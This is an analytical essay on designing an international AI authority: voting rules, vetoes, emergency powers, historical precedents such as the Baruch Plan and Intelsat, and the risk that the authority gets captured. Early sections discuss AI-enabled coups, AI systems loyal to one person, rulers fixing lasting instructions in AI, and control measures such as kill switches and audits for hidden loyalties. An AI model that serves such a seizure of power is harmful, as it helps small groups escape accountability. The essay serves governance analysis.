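### Nobody left to refuse

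Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people have refused. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which limits their power. Advanced AI could remove this limit, according to *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how small groups could seize power. A leader could replace these people with AI systems loyal to one person, and military robots would be the most worrying case. Armed forces will probably be careful with such systems at first, but competition between them could lead them to rush adoption.

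Carvalho describes an economic version of the same change. Owners of capital have historically needed workers, and states have needed large populations to be rich and strong. If AI and robots did most of the work, elites would have less reason to pay for public education or accept a democracy that could tax them. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme, and it would take far more automation than replacing an office of inspectors. But if it happened, workers could no longer use a general strike to put pressure on those in power.

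Civil servants can also check an authority's power by resisting improper orders. An inspector who receives one can ask for it in writing, work slowly, resign or call a journalist. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, expect AGI to take over many decisions that now depend on an official's judgement. An AI system would resist an improper order only if its designers had intended it to, and whoever controlled its instructions could remove that behaviour.

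Scher proposes having an AI system read companies' code in place of human inspectors. This is one of the better ideas for protecting privacy, but it would leave fewer people inside the authority who could notice if the authority was ignoring one member's violations. An authority that used such a system would need some human inspectors with enough access to check the system's work, even if that meant somewhat less privacy.

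A joint project with superintelligence could probably replace the most people. An inspectorate would have almost no soldiers of its own and would depend on its members' armies to enforce its decisions. It would become more dangerous if the strongest members automated their armies, which they might do for reasons unrelated to the authority.

### Choosing who comes next

Dictatorships often weaken after the dictator dies. In a 2005 post for Econlib, Caplan cites the Soviet Union, which killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and China, where Deng Xiaoping let people return to relatively normal lives after Mao. To last, a totalitarian regime therefore has to produce successors who still believe in it. But it also has to keep up with freer rivals, which means exposing its future leaders to foreign ideas that may weaken their faith. Caplan concludes that the great political danger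 is movement towards world government, because a regime without rivals could keep its successors isolated at little disadvantage to itself.

For Caplan, the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. He worries about genetic engineering in the hands of governments. AI could solve the problem more effectively, because a ruler could give lasting instructions to an AI that never retires and can be copied. The ruler's successors might then hold office without real power, which would stay with the AI.

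An international body can manage succession more easily than a dictator can, since organisations routinely outlive their staff. Control depends on who chooses the new members. If the council picks its own members, or can veto candidates who want to reform it, the same group may stay in charge for generations without a police state. A sunset clause would help only if outsiders could enforce it.

Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's post, replied that a world government would lack the foreign enemy that dictators use to justify extraordinary powers. This is a good point about world government in general, but an AI authority could always point to the threat of a hidden AI project, because nobody could prove that none existed.

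### Would it last?

In *Perpetual Peace*, his 1795 essay on ending war, Immanuel Kant accepted that, in theory, states should submit to common laws as individuals had done, which would eventually produce a world republic. But states refuse this in practice, so he settled for an alliance that prevents war and gradually spreads. He warned against one power outgrowing the others until it became a universal monarchy. He thought even separate states that might go to war were better than that, because laws lose force as the area of government expands, and the resulting "soulless despotism" finally collapses into anarchy.

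Kant's warning therefore applies more to an authority captured by its strongest member than to a federation that countries join freely. He also expected the despotism to fall apart, partly because nobody could govern so large an area well. That was reasonable when an order took weeks or months to reach a distant province. AI that could monitor every province at once and act on what it detected would remove much of this difficulty. Kant's main reason for expecting the despotism to end is now weaker than his reasons for fearing it.

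Bostrom thinks a singleton might stay stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. He adds that cryptography could make some kinds of strongly centralised singleton harder to form. He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to arise eventually, and doesn't think this would necessarily be bad, since it could end arms races and wouldn't have to be rigid or keep trying to expand its powers.

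Caplan is more worried. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, he estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. He lowers the estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one.

These are guesses, as Caplan says, and they don't fit together well. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of a single world state is at most 20%. But Caplan also writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries, which would put the overall risk above 12%. The 25% also includes worlds in which a totalitarian state conquered all the others, so it doesn't measure the danger of joining a federation by treaty.

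Read literally, Caplan's estimates understate the risk from an inspectorate. They put it in his safest case because it would leave the number of countries unchanged, but a country can keep its flag and parliament after losing the ability to defy anyone. The estimates are more useful as an argument that the risk is lower when more states remain able to refuse. In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan argued that a world government set up to prevent other catastrophes could well end in totalitarianism, which he considers the greater danger. The investor Peter Thiel has since expressed a similar fear in religious terms.

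### What experts expect without an authority

Refusing to create an authority would not keep power dispersed. In the largest recent survey on the subject, published in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

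For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, then assuming practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Concentration of power, called "power centralization" in the study, had an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just below the three highest risks at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed (95% confidence interval 12.1–24.8%), and 11% with the extra efforts. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

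The 18% covers more than the chance of a world dictatorship. Saeri and colleagues define the risk as AI concentrating power and resources within certain groups, with the benefits shared unfairly. A catastrophe could mean authoritarian lock-in or financial losses above $100 billion. An AI monopoly could plausibly cost its customers and competitors that much while leaving every government in place. The study acknowledges that lock-in might be far worse than other outcomes at the same level.

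The 18% figure may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risks may be unusually worried about them, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters do. The experts also disagreed more about concentration of power than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. But even a third of that figure, 6% over five years, would be alarming.

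The survey had no question on whether a global AI authority would reduce the risk or add to it. But the experts gave governments, regulators and standards bodies much of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks, alongside the developers of general-purpose AI. That suggests they see a need for public power over AI companies, but a national competition regulator would meet that need just as well as an international inspectorate.

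### One to ten people

Scher and colleagues reply to fears of authoritarian rule by arguing that, without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, probably through a private company with very little public oversight.

The figure doesn't account for what a government would do. If MacAskill and Hadshar are right, a state that saw one of its companies becoming extremely powerful would take control of it. The small group might then be a president and a few advisers instead of a chief executive and a few directors. A president would at least start out facing courts, a legislature and elections, though a superintelligence could help someone get round all three. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the state to take control hastily and without involving other countries, which is one reason they prefer a multilateral project from the start.

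The comparison also depends heavily on how quickly AGI leads to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States is about six months ahead of China. If the step took three months, the leader would finish before its rival had begun, and a handful of people could well gain unmatched power. An inspectorate that prevented this would be much safer, even with a serious risk of capture. If the step took five years, the rival would be only six months behind throughout, and governments would have time to pass laws, break up companies or steal the technology. An authority could then easily concentrate more power than the outcome it was meant to prevent.

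A joint project gains less from this comparison than an inspectorate does. It would need the same rapid progress as a company to take over the world, so if progress is fast, it replaces one dangerous leader with another, though more governments would have a say in running it. If progress is slow, neither could take over. An inspectorate could still be captured when progress is slow, so the danger it poses doesn't shrink along with the danger it guards against.

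If several companies and states had superintelligence at about the same time, no single group of ten people would rule. Citizens might still have little freedom, because each government could use AI against its own population. Bullock and colleagues warn of the opposite failure, in which companies and other groups become so capable that states can no longer govern. A world with several powers could also be violent, and avoiding arms races is one of Bostrom's main reasons for taking a singleton seriously. But people could at least flee from one power to another, and one power's mistake would not bind everyone. Much would then depend on whether the powers could avoid war, and a narrow agreement to inspect each other's most dangerous projects might be enough to prevent one.

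Superintelligence might also be so much harder to build than researchers think that it never arrives. Then there would never have been ten people to fear, and the world would have accepted an inspectorate's intrusions mainly to prevent something impossible, although the limits might have reduced ordinary misuse. The mistake would also be difficult to discover, because the research ban would stop the experiments most likely to show that progress had stalled. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping the restrictions until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success. If superintelligence were impossible, researchers might never be able to show that they could align it, and the restrictions could continue indefinitely. The founders could reduce this danger by deciding in advance what evidence would show that the threat had been overestimated, and by letting people whose jobs don't depend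 on the answer judge that evidence.

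## Who controls the authority: members, votes and vetoes

In June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if an international authority took over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country. The talks failed, partly because the Americans and the Soviets disagreed about whether a country should be able to veto its own punishment. People designing an AI authority have to settle the same question, and the three most developed proposals differ widely on it.

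### The Baruch Plan

The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. Its main technical adviser was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought inspections alone could not stop countries from building bombs, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). It wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and thorium, from the mines onwards, and to run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could keep ordinary nuclear power plants, which the authority would license and inspect. The authority would spread its own plants over several countries, so that no single country would be left with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

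International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out, a government would have broken the rules just by having its own uranium enrichment plant, whatever it said the plant was for. The MIRI draft applies the same idea by banning large AI clusters outside declared facilities.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, changed it to leave mining and refining to private companies and to add swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted to remove the veto. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five permanent members agreed, so any of the five could have built a bomb in secret and then blocked its own punishment. *312 Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from Evatt to his colleagues in the Australian government,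 quotes Baruch's speech: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements." The speech was well received, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

The Soviet Union had good reasons to dislike the clause. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) quotes the historian Nic Lewis, who says the Soviets thought the United States already had an unfair advantage in the Security Council. The order of the steps also favored the United States, since the plan started with a survey of Soviet resources and let the Americans keep their bombs until later stages. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have abandoned the process halfway, having given up little and learned where the Soviet uranium was.

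Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. His plan would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

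At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan and none voted against it. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to end the plan, because international control was pointless without the Soviets. Moscow could expect to lose by ten to two without a veto, which is why it wanted to keep one.

### Would a better rule have saved it?

The Baruch Plan would probably have failed even without the dispute over the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the failure as "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. By mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviets wanted propaganda too, along with information about the American programme. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and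 Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. The Soviet Union was building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

Baruch risked the agreement over a veto clause that may not have been worth the fight, because it would have changed little in a crisis. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that if the system had broken down, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, which a country could make with or without the Council's permission. The control plan described in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* even suggested that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence.

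Zaidi and Dafoe's main lesson for other technologies is that governments may adopt radical plans after a shock, but for very mixed reasons and sometimes only briefly. If an American president endorsed a global AI authority tomorrow, a useful question would be what the president expected to lose if the talks failed. They also warn that whoever cooperates first takes a risk. China could make the same complaint as the Soviet Union did if it had to declare its data centres while American companies kept their best models secret.

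The technical assumptions of 1946 were wrong too. Uranium was much more common than people believed, and the "denatured" fuel that countries were supposed to use safely in their reactors does not exist. An AI authority that relies on chips being scarce could make a similar mistake.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that AI differs from it in important ways. States controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies lead in AI and already sell it around the world. A country also gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. Both differences make agreement harder. However, the great powers of 2021, when they wrote, knew far more about each other than Truman and Stalin did.

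### A council of two

Scher and colleagues keep the veto and give it to the United States and China. These two countries would be the first members of the Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. Together they would set policy, fund the authority and appoint its Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once. They could also recall the Director-General early, but this would presumably need both votes, so either government could keep a Director-General it liked in office until the term ended.

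In an emergency, the Director-General could act alone to change the compute limits, the size above which owners must declare a cluster, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

A veto can protect freedom or threaten it, depending on what happens when there is no agreement. China would be protected if it could block a surprise inspection of a Chinese site, but a company in Kenya would be restricted if a Chinese inspector could refuse to approve a training run in Nairobi. A government that wanted weaker compute limits would only have to keep refusing to update them, because a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve.

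Every other country would have to follow decisions it could neither make nor block. The council could invite some of them to take part in its debates, and Scher and colleagues expect it to admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. But each new member would add a veto. If each member voted by tossing a coin, a council of two would pass one in four proposals and a council of five one in 32. This simplified calculation shows why the two founders might call a larger council impractical, even if they had other reasons for keeping it small.

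### What a vote is worth

Weighted voting, which gives members different numbers of votes, looks like a compromise between vetoes and equality. But a member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. A common way to measure voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. It looks at every combination of members that could pass a proposal and counts how often each member is decisive, meaning that the proposal would fail without it. If member *i* is decisive *d(i)* times, its index is

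B(i) = d(i) / (sum of *d* over all members)

Suppose four countries have 40, 20, 20 and 20 votes. There are 16 possible combinations of countries voting yes, including none and all four.

With a simple majority, a proposal needs more than 50 votes. The large country can pass it with any one, two or three of the others, and the three small countries can pass it without the large one. That makes eight winning combinations. The large country is decisive in six of them, and each small country in two.

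With a two-thirds rule, a proposal needs at least 67 votes. The three small countries have only 60, so they can no longer pass anything by themselves. The large country needs the votes of at least two of them to pass a proposal.

| | Simple majority | Two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| Winning combinations | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Large country's Banzhaf index | 6/12 = 50% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Each small country's index | 2/12 = 17% | 2/10 = 20% |
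| Winning combinations that need the large country | 6 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Winning combinations that need a given small country | 2 of 8 | 2 of 4 |

Under the two-thirds rule, the large country's index falls from 50% to 40%, but it gains a veto. The index combines the power to pass proposals with the power to block them, and the rule makes passing them harder and blocking them easier. A government that mostly wants to be left alone should prefer the two-thirds rule, even if its index is lower. Small countries also become better at blocking, but the body passes proposals half as often.

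The index treats all combinations as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some countries are close allies. It is more useful for finding out what rules permit than for predicting how members will vote.

### How Intelsat shared control

Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, used weighted votes for decades. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that the United States had 60.1% of the votes at the organisation's start in 1964 and that its share could never fall below 50.5%. Votes depended on estimated telephone traffic, including long-distance domestic calls. Counting those calls helped the United States because of its traffic with Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

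For fourteen kinds of important decision, the Americans needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. On contracts, budgets and a few other matters, they needed only another 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

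The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations because it expected them to want one vote per country, and feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay. But it kept its promise to give its partners new terms later, and from 1973 the permanent agreement capped the US share of the vote at 40%.

A country with 40% of the votes can normally block anything that needs two thirds. The permanent agreement dealt with this by adding a second way to pass a decision. Under the treaty text in JAXA's *Article IX*, a substantive proposal passed if at least four governors with two thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three of the governors did, however few votes they had. The United States therefore needed three other governors to join it in blocking a proposal.

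A similar rule would give each country in the four-country example an equal index of 25%. If either two thirds of the votes or any three countries could pass a proposal, every group of three would win and no smaller group could, so the large country's extra votes would give it no extra power. Intelsat had about twenty governors, and large shares still mattered there, but no governor had a veto alone.

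Intelsat also let five or more small members from the same region share a governor, even if their combined investment was tiny. Only five such groups could have seats at a time.

The United States agreed to give up influence because it wanted to start quickly and expected other countries to catch up in satellite technology anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make such a deal over AGI if it expected its lead to grow. AGI might also help its largest owner break the agreement by force, which a satellite network could not do.

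### A coalition with one dominant member

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to a joint AI project. It says the details are almost certainly wrong and are meant to give others something concrete to criticise. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members could not use more than 10^27 FLOP to train a model without the project's permission.

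Each country's votes would depend on how many shares it owned. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that keep to the compute limit and don't attack members. It would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and companies, though companies could not vote.

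Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Its Banzhaf index would be 100%, meaning that no other member's vote could change the result. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the plan is meant to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and leave daily operations to the United States, which makes it more feasible and less bureaucratic.

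Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. These decisions include which rules the AI must follow, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). The United States would have a veto, because all the other members together would have only 48% of the votes. But its power would still be substantially checked, because it would need five other founders to agree before it could pass a major decision, and any four founders could block one.

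The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out the second condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. The United States could then reach that threshold with the votes of countries that had bought shares, without the support of any other founder. If companies bought the whole 23% and only shares with voting rights counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just enough to pass any major decision alone, including an amendment to the treaty. It could also have this majority before the project had sold any of those shares. This looks like an oversight, and the other eight governments would want to correct it before signing.

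In Forethought's simple model, each leader has a 20% chance of trying to make the project autocratic. A major decision would need the support of six founders, so the chance that all six would try is 0.2^6, or about 0.006%, if the leaders are independent. An ordinary decision would need only the American president, so the chance would still be 20%. The protection therefore depends on which decisions count as major. The draft treaty's list of major decisions doesn't mention who guards the data centres or audits the AI for hidden loyalties, though both could matter in an attempt to seize the project.

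Forethought adds physical checks in case the United States ignores the rules. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, which two thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock. These checks may well protect the smaller founders better than their votes. But the United States could probably disconnect a kill switch on its own territory, and encryption would not protect copies of the weights that someone had already unlocked.

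Countries outside the founding group would have very little influence. A seat on the board would require more than 1% of the investment. Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally among countries and half according to population. If every country were in good standing, India, the world's most populous country, would receive about 0.9% and Kenya about 0.06%, so neither would have a seat unless it bought more shares.

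### An open assembly

Rufo Guerreschi's coalition would open its constituent assembly to every state, whatever its political system. The Trustless Computing Association models the assembly on the American convention of 1787. The assembly would write the charter of a federal organisation with its own AI laboratory, worth at least $15 billion. The coalition hopes to avoid the vetoes that it blames for the failure of the Baruch Plan.

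Each country's share of the votes would initially depend on its population and GDP. The text doesn't specify their relative weights, but if they were equal, China would have roughly 17% of the votes, the United States 15% and India 11%. No country could pass or block a two-thirds decision alone. Kenya would have about 0.4%, several times its share under Forethought's plan.

Guerreschi's group justifies the weights by citing the great differences in power between states and the three billion people who are illiterate or have no internet access. The first reason is realistic, since the United States would be unlikely to join if it had only 4% of the votes, its share of the world's population. The second is hard to follow, because people who cannot read have as much to lose as anyone else, and governments would cast the votes anyway. Weighting by population would also let China's Communist Party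 vote on behalf of 1.4 billion people who cannot remove it from power.

The first seven states and the AI companies that join early may hold the most power under this plan. They would agree on the assembly's initial rules and receive temporary economic and political advantages. They could choose the majority needed for a decision, which can matter as much as the voting weights, as the four-country example shows. It also seems unwise to let AI companies help write the voting rules of a body that may later regulate them.

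An assembly also cannot abolish the most important veto, a state's ability to stay away. Guerreschi's group wants the United States and China to join at the same time, and expects smaller states to build up their own laboratory and supply chain in the meantime. That might give the superpowers a reason to negotiate. But this assembly would start without either of them, and in 1946 the absence of one superpower was enough to defeat a plan that ten countries supported.

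### Should autocracies have a vote?

Forethought thinks a coalition of democracies should control the first project to build AGI if the project might become a de facto world government. Its least controversial reason is that a coalition is more feasible than a global democracy, which would require the United States to give up a great deal of power. Campaigning for a global democracy might only persuade the United States to go ahead alone. This is a strong argument, but it concerns what the United States would accept and doesn't show that the excluded countries deserve less say.

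It also argues that a global democracy could be more likely to turn authoritarian. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. A footnoted version of the note, *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, lists those countries as the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

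The figures apparently come from Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), but Pew's headline figure for all 24 countries is a median of 31%, the same number Forethought gives for the likely members alone. The 64% probably comes from weighting countries by population. India, where 85% approved of at least one of the two systems, has over two fifths of the people in the countries surveyed. Weighting by population makes sense for estimating what would happen under one person, one vote, but it makes the result depend heavily on India.

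That country holds competitive elections, as do most of the others in the survey. Pew did not ask anyone in China or Russia, so the survey can't show that the citizens of autocracies are more authoritarian than other people. Using it to exclude countries would mean excluding India (85%) and Indonesia (77%), whose governments have to win elections.

People who approve of strong leaders in a survey also don't necessarily want to abolish democracy. When Pew Research Center asked people how to improve their democracy, the share who suggested replacing it reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. And governments, not survey respondents, would cast the votes in an international project. Forethought argues more convincingly, without relying on the survey, that autocrats have already shown they are willing to rule without consent and may be more willing than most elected leaders to help turn the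 project into a dictatorship.

Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. This matters to Forethought because it wants a variety of moral views among those in charge, so that at least some of them are thoughtful and the rest have to compromise.

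A logarithmic scale of population is a reasonable way to measure variety if the people counted come from all over the world, because the second hundred million will mostly hold views that someone in the first hundred million already holds. A random hundred million people from around the world would include almost every important moral tradition. The nine proposed founders have about 770 million people, yet none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, and none has a Muslim majority. Adding Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil would add a great deal of variety but barely raise the total on a logarithmic scale.

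The logarithmic scale is much less suitable if representation is also meant to protect people. Being left out harms someone in Lagos just as much when hundreds of millions of people elsewhere already have a vote. On a linear scale, the nine founders represent about 9% of humanity and leave out more than 7 billion people. If the project became a world government, it would rule them too. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect the effects of such AI to fall disproportionately on poorer countries with weak institutions, although richer countries are building most of it.

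Forethought admits that its proposed membership is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible option. Outsiders would be offered a share of the profits, access to AI, and a promise that AI would not be used against their sovereignty. But the members would decide which countries were in good standing, with no vote for the outsiders who most need protection, and a country that lost its standing would also lose the promise.

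Guerreschi's group objects to a club of democracies for three reasons. It thinks preventing dangerous AI requires nearly every country to comply, the club would concentrate wealth and power in very few hands, and many states called undemocratic are legitimate and often about as democratic as Western ones. The first two objections are serious. The third is true of some countries but not of those that imprison opposition candidates.

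Giving an autocratic government a vote also doesn't give its people a say. A Uyghur in Xinjiang might be no safer if Beijing had 17% of the votes on the use of superintelligence, and could be in more danger. This is the best reason to keep autocracies out of a joint project, though it leaves open how anyone else would represent their citizens. But it is no reason to leave out democracies such as Brazil, Ghana and Uruguay, which are not among the founders because they neither share intelligence with the United States nor make essential parts for chips.

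The argument is also weaker for an inspectorate, which would have no superintelligence to misuse. Inspectors can't work in Chinese data centres without China's consent, and China is unlikely to give it to a body that treats it as an outsider. In a joint project, democracies could run the project while other countries had only the power to block. Non-members might, for example, have a collective veto over any use of the AI against one of them. This veto would not help an autocrat take control of the project, and if the excluded countries also held some of the keys needed to run the AI, they would not have to rely on a promise.

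## Limits on its mandate: reserved powers, emergency rules, expiry and exit

A country that loses a vote, or never had one, is still protected if the authority has no power over the matter. Proposals for an AI authority try to limit its power by leaving some matters to states, putting time limits on emergency orders, requiring members to renegotiate by a certain date, or letting members leave. Older institutions have used all four methods, with mixed results.

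### Powers the authority would not have

In Guerreschi's plan, subsidiarity protects communities and citizens as well as states. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* describes an organisation that would take on only the powers that cannot reliably be left to them. States, communities and citizens would otherwise decide for themselves how to use AI, within a global definition of "safe AGI".

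That definition would matter more than the principle, and the organisation would write and regularly update it. Suppose it first defines a model as safe if it can't help someone design a pathogen. A Sámi language model is then a matter for Sámi speakers. If the organisation later decides that a safe model must also be unable to sway large numbers of voters, it gains control of almost every capable language model without an amendment to the charter.

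Scher and colleagues also say that their draft centralises only the few functions that need it. The clearest freedom it reserves is that training runs below 10^22 FLOP need nobody's approval. A company can check its compliance with a numerical threshold much more easily than with a principle, but the technical body can change the threshold, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

The European Union has the most experience with subsidiarity. Since December 2009, national parliaments have been able to defend it through the "yellow card" procedure. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers. When the European Commission proposes a law, parliaments have eight weeks to object that the EU should leave the matter to its member states. If the objections reach a third of all votes, or a quarter for laws on policing and criminal justice, the Commission has to reconsider.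 It can keep the proposal if it gives reasons.

Between 2009 and 2024, parliaments reached the threshold three times. In 2012 the Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike but denied breaching subsidiarity. In 2013 it kept its plan for a European public prosecutor, whose office opened in 2021 in the countries that chose to take part. In 2016 it kept a proposal on the pay of workers sent abroad by their employers, which became law two years later.

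One withdrawal in fifteen years is a poor record, although the Commission may also have dropped some ideas early because it expected objections. The 2016 case suggests another problem, because the parliaments that objected were complaining mainly about the law's content and not about which level of government should pass it. They came from eleven countries, ten of them in central and eastern Europe, where many companies competed abroad on lower wages, so they had good reason to dislike the law. Countries would probably use a yellow card for AI in the same way, which is no great harm if it gives small members some influence.

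An AI version would need to do more than make the authority reconsider. For example, if a third of member parliaments objected to a new restriction, it could lapse unless most member governments voted to keep it. The eight-week period would also be difficult to apply to emergency orders. Under the MIRI draft, these could last 30 days, so they would expire or become permanent before the parliaments had to reply. The EU allows exceptions to the eight weeks in urgent cases, and an authority founded because of an emergency might claim that exception for most of what it did.

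### The WHO's sovereignty clause

Another method is to list what the body may not do. In May 2025, after three years of negotiation, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement by consensus (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). Under its sovereignty clause, as quoted by the news site MyJoyOnline, nothing in the agreement gives the WHO's staff or Director-General authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. The clause specifically rules out requiring countries to ban travellers, mandate vaccines or impose lockdowns.

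The Pandemic Agreement's sovereignty clause could hardly be plainer, but it didn't win over the United States. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that the country took no part in the final negotiations. UN Geneva's *Nations adopt historic pledge to guard against future pandemics* (2025) quotes Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, who told the Assembly that the agreement would "lock in all of the dysfunction" of the WHO's response to pandemics. He was objecting to the institution as well as its legal powers, and no sovereignty clause could address his objection to the institution.

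In July 2025 the United States also rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, an older set of binding rules on outbreaks. Kennedy's department argued that the amendments would let the WHO order lockdowns and travel restrictions. This objection was mostly wrong, because the WHO can only recommend such measures, but it was politically effective. President Trump had already ordered withdrawal from the WHO that January, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

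An AI authority should expect at least as much suspicion as the WHO, since it would be able to give orders. It also couldn't copy the WHO's clause disclaiming any power to impose lockdowns. The WHO gave up very little because it had never had that power, but an AI inspectorate that could not require anything of its members could not stop a training run. Its founders would need a narrower list of prohibitions, which might forbid it to control what legal models say, to use its inspections to enforce tax or immigration law, or to make approval of a training run depend on how a government votes elsewhere. The list would reassure people only if emergency orders could not override it.

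### Thirty days at a time

The Director-General can issue the MIRI draft's 30-day emergency orders alone if "inaction poses a security risk", a phrase the draft doesn't define.

Suppose that on 1 March a researcher in Seoul posts a method that makes training ten times as efficient. That evening the Director-General cuts the ceiling on training from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP, reduces the undeclared allowance from 16 H100-equivalents to two, and bans further work on the method. The Nairobi company's run of 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP is still just legal. A university in Accra has 12 H100s, which it did not have to declare until that evening, and its cluster is now illegal. The research ban forces a doctoral student in Toronto to abandon a thesis.

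This response is reasonable because waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree could take weeks, and meanwhile thousands of people could try the method. The order lapses on 31 March unless both governments approve it. If they do, the new limits stay in force and no other country gets a vote. If either refuses, the old limits return, even though the method is still on the internet and the danger hasn't changed.

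The Director-General could then sign an almost identical order the same day, since the draft doesn't forbid it. Twelve such orders would cover nearly a year, and 49 would cover a four-year term. It is unclear whether Council members could veto these orders. They have a general veto over the technical body's decisions, but the emergency clause mentions the veto only for the period after the first 30 days. If the veto also applies from the first day, the United States or China could end an order immediately, but the university in Accra would depend on one of them choosing to do so. If it applies only after 30 days, each new order would escape it. Dismissing the Director-General takes both governments, so the support of just one would be enough to keep the emergency orders coming and get round the other's veto.

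The clause also allows the Director-General to loosen limits. Someone might argue, for instance, that a country under cyberattack urgently needs a better defensive model. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days, more than most of the leading models of 2026 needed. The model would still exist after the limit returned on schedule. American and Chinese inspectors would normally have to approve the run, unless the order had also raised the threshold for approval. The simplest remedy is to let emergency orders tighten limits but not relax them.

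Repeated orders are harder to prevent. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months, and the WHO can extend them, but not beyond the second annual Assembly after it declares the emergency. Yet it declared an emergency over polio in May 2014 and kept renewing its recommendations for more than ten years. This did little harm, because polio had not gone away and governments were free to ignore the advice. If the orders were binding, repeated renewal could make an emergency regime permanent.

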